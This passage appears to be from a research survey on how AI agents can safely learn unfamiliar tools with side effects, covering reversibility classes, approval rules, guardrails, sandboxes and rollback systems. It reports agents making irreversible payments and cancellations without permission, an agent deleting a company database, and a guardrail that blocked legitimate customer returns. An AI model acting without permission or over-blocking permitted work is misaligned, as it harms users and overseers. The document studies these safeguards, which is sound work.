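The improvement discovery rate roughly indicates how much an old library hinders agents. With an unchanged library, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.5 scored about 2.5 points lower on tasks with newly shortened routes than on all tasks. With incremental updates, the gap was 0.3 points for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 1.6 for GPT-5.5. Updating therefore seems to help agents find shorter routes, although the two groups of tasks may differ in difficulty.

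STEWARD's manager may recommend a cheaper tool only if successful runs show that it has the same requirements and effects as the old one. An agent must therefore have tried `book_stay` before the manager can add it to a skill. To prompt such a trial, the system could compare the tool lists after each update and have an agent test any new tool that overlaps with a stored skill. For `book_stay`, the agent could book the same five nights both ways and compare the resulting records. On the live service, this test would book ten nights that no guest had requested.

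## Experimenting with tools that have side effects

The test of `book_stay` would make ten unwanted bookings, but the agent would know that in advance. With an unfamiliar tool, it may not know whether a trial call will read a record, charge a card, delete a booking or email a guest. It can find out by making the call, but only after the tool has acted.

### Subtracting the expected harm

Expected information gain ignores what a call does to the world. To account for this, an agent can subtract the harm it expects:

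```
value(c) = v · EIG(c) − Σₕ P(h) · harm(c, h)
```

Here *c* is the call, *h* is a possible explanation of how the tool works, and *v* is the value of one bit of information, measured in later mistakes avoided. *Agentic Data Environments* (Ang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes the value of automation in general as benefits minus costs, and points out that the benefits build up slowly over many successes, while a single failure can be sudden and hard to reverse.

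Suppose the hotel adds a tool called `close_booking`, with the description "Closes a booking." The agent considers four meanings equally likely:

| What the tool might do | Harm if the agent tries it on a guest's upcoming booking |
|---|---|
| Archive the record | €0 |
| Cancel the booking with a refund | €20 in staff time |
| Check the guests out and charge for the full stay | €100 |
| Cancel the booking without a refund | €200 |

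Trying the tool on a guest's booking would show which meaning is right, for a gain of 2 bits. The agent could instead use a read-only tool to look up a booking that staff closed last week. Its status would be "archived", "cancelled" or "completed", but the record wouldn't show whether the guest got a refund, so the gain is 1.5 bits. If a bit is worth €20, the two calls compare like this:

```
Try it on a guest's booking:   20 · 2.0 − (0 + 20 + 100 + 200) / 4 = −€40
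Read a closed booking:         20 · 1.5 − 0                        =  €30
```

The most informative call is the wrong choice here, because a bit of information would have to be worth more than €160 for it to be the better one. The alert-investigating agent in *HESP* divides information by cost, which ranks the calls but can't show when none of them is worth making. Subtracting each call's cost from the value of its information can show that.

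Rare disasters matter more in this calculation than for information gain. If there were also a 1% chance that `close_booking` deleted all the hotel's records, at a cost of €10,000, the information from trying it would be worth about €1 more, but the expected harm would rise by €99. An agent that hasn't thought of this possibility will often underestimate the harm.

Confidence is also a poor guide to safety. In *SPECMEM*, Song, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied speeding up agents by finding a similar past call and running it before the model finishes writing the new one. If the guess is wrong, the system may already have sent an email or made a payment. The researchers rated each unsafe tool's severity from 1 to 10 and added up the ratings for the wrong calls that ran. Requiring a close match with a past request didn't prevent these mistakes, because an outdated call can look as similar as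 a correct one. Waiting to run any tool declared to have an irreversible effect prevented them, provided the declarations were right, but also delayed correct calls.

### Undo, compensate or neither

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, sort agents' actions into five reversibility classes. The hotel examples here are invented:

| Class | What recovery takes | Hotel example | Suggested policy |
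|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | Nothing, because the call changes nothing | Look up a booking | Act |
| R1 | The agent restores the exact earlier state | Edit a private note after saving a copy | Act, then notify |
| R2 | A further action gives an acceptable result at a known, limited cost | Make a booking with a €10 cancellation fee | Ask, or use an agreed budget |
| R3 | A person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Change who can open the booking system | Ask each time |
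| R4 | No recovery is possible | Email a guest's details to a stranger | Never act alone |

A call belongs in R1 only if the full earlier state is available, the agent can restore it without a person's help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. A call with several effects takes the class of its worst effect. The software assigns R4 to any call it doesn't recognise.

The classes don't cover malfunctions, where a call does something other than what the agent asked, and this is a serious limitation for probe calls. `book_room` may be in R2 because the agent can cancel a booking for a small fee, but it won't know to cancel if it never realises it booked the wrong day.

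Waghmare and Sufi labelled 536 tools on 20 MCP servers. About 62% couldn't change anything (R0). Of the 203 that could, 115 (57%) were labelled irreversible (R4). These are draft labels for a chosen set of servers, so they don't show how common irreversible tools are in general.

Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, instead give each call a reversibility score between 0 and 1. Someone first writes down which tools can undo or compensate for which others. Before the agent makes a call that would change something, the POLAR software looks for a sequence of calls that would reverse it and scores each step:

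```
reversible:     w
compensable:    w · (1 − loss)
irreversible:   0
```

Here *w* is the author's confidence in that entry. Some actions are reversible only under a condition, such as a cancellation deadline, and score 0 when the condition doesn't hold. A sequence gets the score of its lowest-scoring step, and POLAR blocks the call if that score is below 0.80. For example, if `book_room` has a confidence of 0.95 and the cancellation fee counts as a loss of 0.10, the booking scores 0.855 and goes ahead. If the author had also listed the confirmation email to the guest as an irreversible effect, the score would be 0.

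Kang and colleagues tested POLAR with six models on τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks. On airline tasks, the average score (out of 1) rose by 0.11 to 0.18 for the four weakest models but fell for the other two. Across all three kinds of task, it rose in only 8 of the 18 combinations of model and task type. On shop tasks, gpt-oss-120B's average fell from 0.46 to 0.21. The tool calls POLAR blocked most often there were for returns and exchanges, which customers may well have asked for.

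Even the airline gains may have little to do with reversibility. In one test, Kang and colleagues removed the entries POLAR used to find ways to reverse airline calls, so the system blocked nearly every change. Qwen3-8B's score still rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 with the full system. The scores also don't measure how much harm POLAR prevented, because nobody labelled which blocked calls were harmful.

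### Where labels come from and how they fail

Under the Model Context Protocol, developers can attach hints to their tools. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), these hints indicate whether a tool only reads data, does something irreversible, is safe to repeat or affects outside services. Under the protocol, clients should not trust the hints unless they trust the server.

Many tools have no hints. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) found none on 58.8% of 2,766 tools from randomly chosen servers. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (2026) found at least one hint on 74% of 98,291 tools, but a single publisher accounts for a large share of them. Only 3.1% of the tools in that sample had a hint declaring them destructive. *When Neither Side Confirms* (2026) classified 319 of 1,519 tools (21%) in 40 code repositories as destructive. The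 samples differ, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that developers leave many destructive tools unmarked.

Other people can label tools too, but they don't always agree, and when they disagree, any of the labels could be wrong. Waghmare and Sufi drafted their labels with AI assistance. Sufi then rated 148 of the tools, mostly by approving suggestions from an AI system. The new ratings matched the draft for 75 tools, were more cautious for 67, and were less cautious for 6. Developers' hints also led to a different class from the draft label for 118 of 481 tools. Ten tools that the draft put in R4 had a read-only hint.

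If a label is too cautious, the agent asks for needless approval or can't do its job, as may have happened in POLAR's shop tasks. A label that is too lenient lets the call run without a check. One AI suggestion in Sufi's review labeled a browser search tool read-only, although it has an option that saves the results to a file. The draft put Git commits, which save a version of a project's code, in R1. But when a merge was in progress, the documented undo command didn't restore the merge information.

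### Updates that widen what a tool may do

A correct label can become wrong when the tool changes. *SchemaCaps* gives the example of Desktop Commander, whose `execute_command` tool accepted a command and a time limit in version 0.1.34. Version 0.1.35 also accepted the name of any shell, the program that interprets the command. Every old call still worked, but a safety rule written for one shell may not restrict commands in another.

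The study examined 604 releases of 39 MCP servers and found 580 compatible changes to tools' input schemas. Of these, 412 allowed fields or values that the old schema didn't. At least 76 added or widened an argument that affects what the tool acts on, where it sends data or how it runs. Two servers accounted for most of these cases, so such changes may be rare on other servers.

The researchers also looked at eight MCP clients and related products, and could determine the behaviour of six. None of the six asked the user to approve a tool again after such a change. An exploring agent may be especially exposed, since trying new optional arguments is a natural way to learn a tool.

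The proposed solution is to ask for approval again only if the new schema accepts something that the approved one didn't, or if the software can't determine whether it does. On the releases in the study, this would have required 645 new approvals, compared with 1,197 for asking after every schema change. Asking only when old calls stop working would have required 617, but would have missed all 412 changes that widened what a schema accepts. None of these rules can detect a silent change, such as a new date order in `book_room`.

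### Small models trained on tool effects

An accurate label helps only if the agent acts on it. In *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, Kovalenko and Redchych (2026) tried to teach small models to do this. They built a simulated office and labelled each tool according to whether it computes something, reads data, makes a correctable change or does something irreversible. They then used the labels to produce training examples in which the agent asks before it deletes an event or sends an email.

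On office tasks, Qwen3-4B's success rate rose from 53% to 99%. Before training, it made 94 irreversible calls without permission in 498 tasks, while the first trained version made none. Kovalenko and Redchych then tested the model on 547 tasks in an online shop with tools it had never seen. These are the October 2026 results:

| Version of Qwen3-4B | Shop tasks completed | Payments, cancellations and refunds without permission |
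|---|---|---|
| No further training | 74.4% | 7 |
| Trained on office tasks | 82.6% | 24 |
| The same, with visible labels and varied tool names | 83.9% | 19 |
| Trained on office tasks, plus examples of declining when no tool fits | 73.9% | 64 |

Training on office tasks helped the model complete more shop tasks, but it acted without permission more than three times as often. Kovalenko and Redchych say this happened because the model never saw the labels during this training. It seems to have learned to ask before using tools with particular names, rather than before irreversible actions in general. Adding the labels to the tool descriptions and varying some tool names helped only a little, and the improvement could be due to chance.

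Three other small models showed the same pattern. Before training, they each made one or two irreversible calls without permission, and afterwards they made 45, 6 and 39. These results suggest that a habit of asking permission can be weakest with unfamiliar tools, where an exploring agent most needs it. All of these models have about 4 billion parameters or fewer, so larger ones may generalise better.

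### Read-only calls and dry runs

An agent can start with calls that only read data. *Building an Internal Coding Agent at Zup* (2026) describes a coding agent whose cautious mode lets it read files without approval but requires approval to edit them or run shell commands. The hotel agent could similarly study old bookings before making a new one. Reading them leaves the stored data unchanged, but they may not show how `book_room` will parse the next date.

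Reading can still leak information, since even a request to load a web page can reveal something to the site's owner. Waghmare and Sufi tested a rule that, once an agent has read data, requires approval for any call that could send data to an unapproved destination. In recordings of attacks on an agent, the rule would have paused the harmful action in all 29 cases where they could identify it. A rule that covered only calls that write data would have paused 18. The other 11 were covered only because the broader rule treated web visits as possible leaks.

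In a dry run, a tool reports what it would do without doing it. A dry run of `book_room` could return "would book 4 March" and show whether the tool reads the day or the month first, without booking a room. Waghmare and Sufi checked two previews of file edits, and neither changed the file. But the developer has to provide this mode and make it match the tool's real behaviour.

An agent also shouldn't assume a tool has a dry-run mode. If `book_room` ignored an unknown `dry_run` argument, as some research APIs ignore unknown filter names, the call would make a real booking.

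### Emulated tools

In 2023, Ruan, Dong and colleagues introduced ToolEmu, in which a language model simulates the tools. Kovalenko and Redchych describe its aim as bringing out an agent's risky actions without real consequences. *Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills* (2026) also used simulated versions of 281 tools, partly because tests on the live ones could have changed real customers' data.

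An emulator keeps the agent's calls away from real systems, but it can't reveal the real tool's undocumented behaviour. An emulated `book_room` would use the emulating model's default date order, which may differ from the real tool's. The agent would learn that order and then use it in real bookings. Emulators are therefore better for testing whether an agent acts safely than for learning how a tool works.

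Simulated data can mislead a model even during practice. The system in *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) lets a model practise on mock banking tools before it writes a program for the real account. The system has to instruct the model not to report a task as unclear just because the mock data lacks the right transaction.

### Branches and saved states

An agent can learn a tool's real behaviour safely by using a copy that runs the real software. Branching makes a copy of the data that the agent can change, examine and discard. Ang and colleagues tested five database systems on this kind of work, and none completed the benchmark. The Neon database completed only 3% of one 1,000-step search because it limits the number of simultaneous branches.

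A copied database also doesn't include changes the agent has made elsewhere. For example, if a Python program has stored part of the original database in memory, that data may no longer match the copy. The agent usually can't copy a hosted service unless the provider offers a way to do so.

Another option is to act on the real system and restore it afterwards. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PLANARIAN*, describe a system that can return an agent's files, running programs and database to an earlier point:

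1. It saves the agent's files and programs and notes its position in the log of outside calls.
2. When the agent later changes the database, the system saves the old values, makes the change and records which rows it affected. If any of these steps fails, none takes effect.
3. To go back, it reverses the database changes, starting with the latest, and then restores the files and programs.

The method is well suited to experiments because it doesn't rewind the agent's context, so the agent can remember what it learned from a failed attempt. The method added only 1% to 3% to completion times on system and database administration tasks. But the prototype can reverse only database commands, and it rejects changes it can't reverse.

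Restoring a saved state can destroy other people's work. Waghmare and Sufi simulated a colleague editing a file after an agent had changed it. Restoring the copy saved before the agent's change erased the colleague's edit every time. Merging the versions preserved the edit when it was in a separate paragraph, but when both edits changed the same line, the software had to leave the conflict for someone to resolve.

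Restoring a saved state also can't take back anything that has left the system. If a test booking triggers a confirmation email, restoring the hotel's database removes the booking but not the email the guest received. Waghmare and Sufi put messages meant for outsiders in R4, even if the sender can delete the stored copy. But they don't count incidental notifications, so a booking that triggers an email could still be in R2.

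### Asking a person

If a person refuses a call, none of its effects happen, including the email. But to decide whether to refuse, the person has to know what the call would do. If the tool's only description is "Closes a booking", a user asked to approve closing booking 4127 may have to guess at the effects, just as the agent does.

Frequent requests may also lead people to approve calls without reading them. In Waghmare and Sufi's analysis of 1,209 ordinary agent runs, asking before every call that could write data would have meant about 1.6 requests per run. *SchemaCaps* raises the concern that even its 645 requests, spread over 21 months, would encourage automatic approval.

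### Predicting consequences or testing them

Software can check a tool call without asking a person, either by having a model predict the consequences or by running the call in a sandbox and observing the result. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, compared these methods on simulated digital work. Qwen3.5-27B proposed each action, and the software could block it and ask for another. The safety score measures how well the agent stayed within its permitted tools, data and recipients. Both scores are out of 100.

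| Information used to check actions | Safety | Task completion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8 | 83.6 |
| Predicted consequences | 85.1 | 82.4 |
| Consequences tested in a sandbox | 84.7 | 78.3 |
| Irrelevant text in the prediction | 88.6 | 71.9 |
| Inverted predictions | 90.1 | 13.7 |

Testing actions in a sandbox was no safer than predicting their consequences, and the agent completed less of its work. A sandbox test covers only one action, but the harm may depend on what the agent does next. More surprisingly, the bad information in the last two rows produced higher safety scores than good information did. Inverted predictions probably blocked most harmless actions, and an agent that does very little breaks few rules. A high safety score is therefore hard to interpret without the completion score.

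Zhao and colleagues tested whether agents followed known rules but did not test whether they learned how a tool works. Running the real tool in a sandbox could still reveal a hidden date order that a model would fail to predict.

### Accidents and the cost of never testing

Agents have damaged live systems, but there seems to be no well-documented case of one doing so by trying out a tool to learn how it worked. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, April 2026) reports that an agent in the code editor Cursor deleted a company's database in nine seconds. Ang and colleagues also mention a deleted production database and a cloud outage. But a destructive call isn't necessarily a failed experiment, since the agent may have misunderstood its task or been sure of the result.

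Forbidding experiments doesn't remove the risk, because an agent that never tests a tool makes its first mistakes during real tasks. Suppose the agent thinks `book_room` is equally likely to read dates day first or month first, and booking the wrong day costs €200. If it books 3 April without testing, the expected loss is €100.

The agent could first make a test booking in its own name for `25/04/2027`. The tool will reject the call if it reads dates month first, or book a room that costs €10 to cancel if it reads them day first. The test costs €5 on average and prevents an expected loss of €100. The result also helps with every later booking until the tool changes.

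Trial and error can also make agents more successful, as it did for ZhuLong's chip-design agent. In a Mario game, Guo and colleagues' agent scored 15 times as high when it could return to saved points and try again. Mistakes did little harm in these cases, but that isn't true with every tool.

An agent can sometimes limit the damage a test might do by choosing the test carefully. For example, to learn how a tool formats emails, it could send one to an address its operator controls. The test could still do harm if the tool ignored the recipient field and emailed everyone on a guest list.
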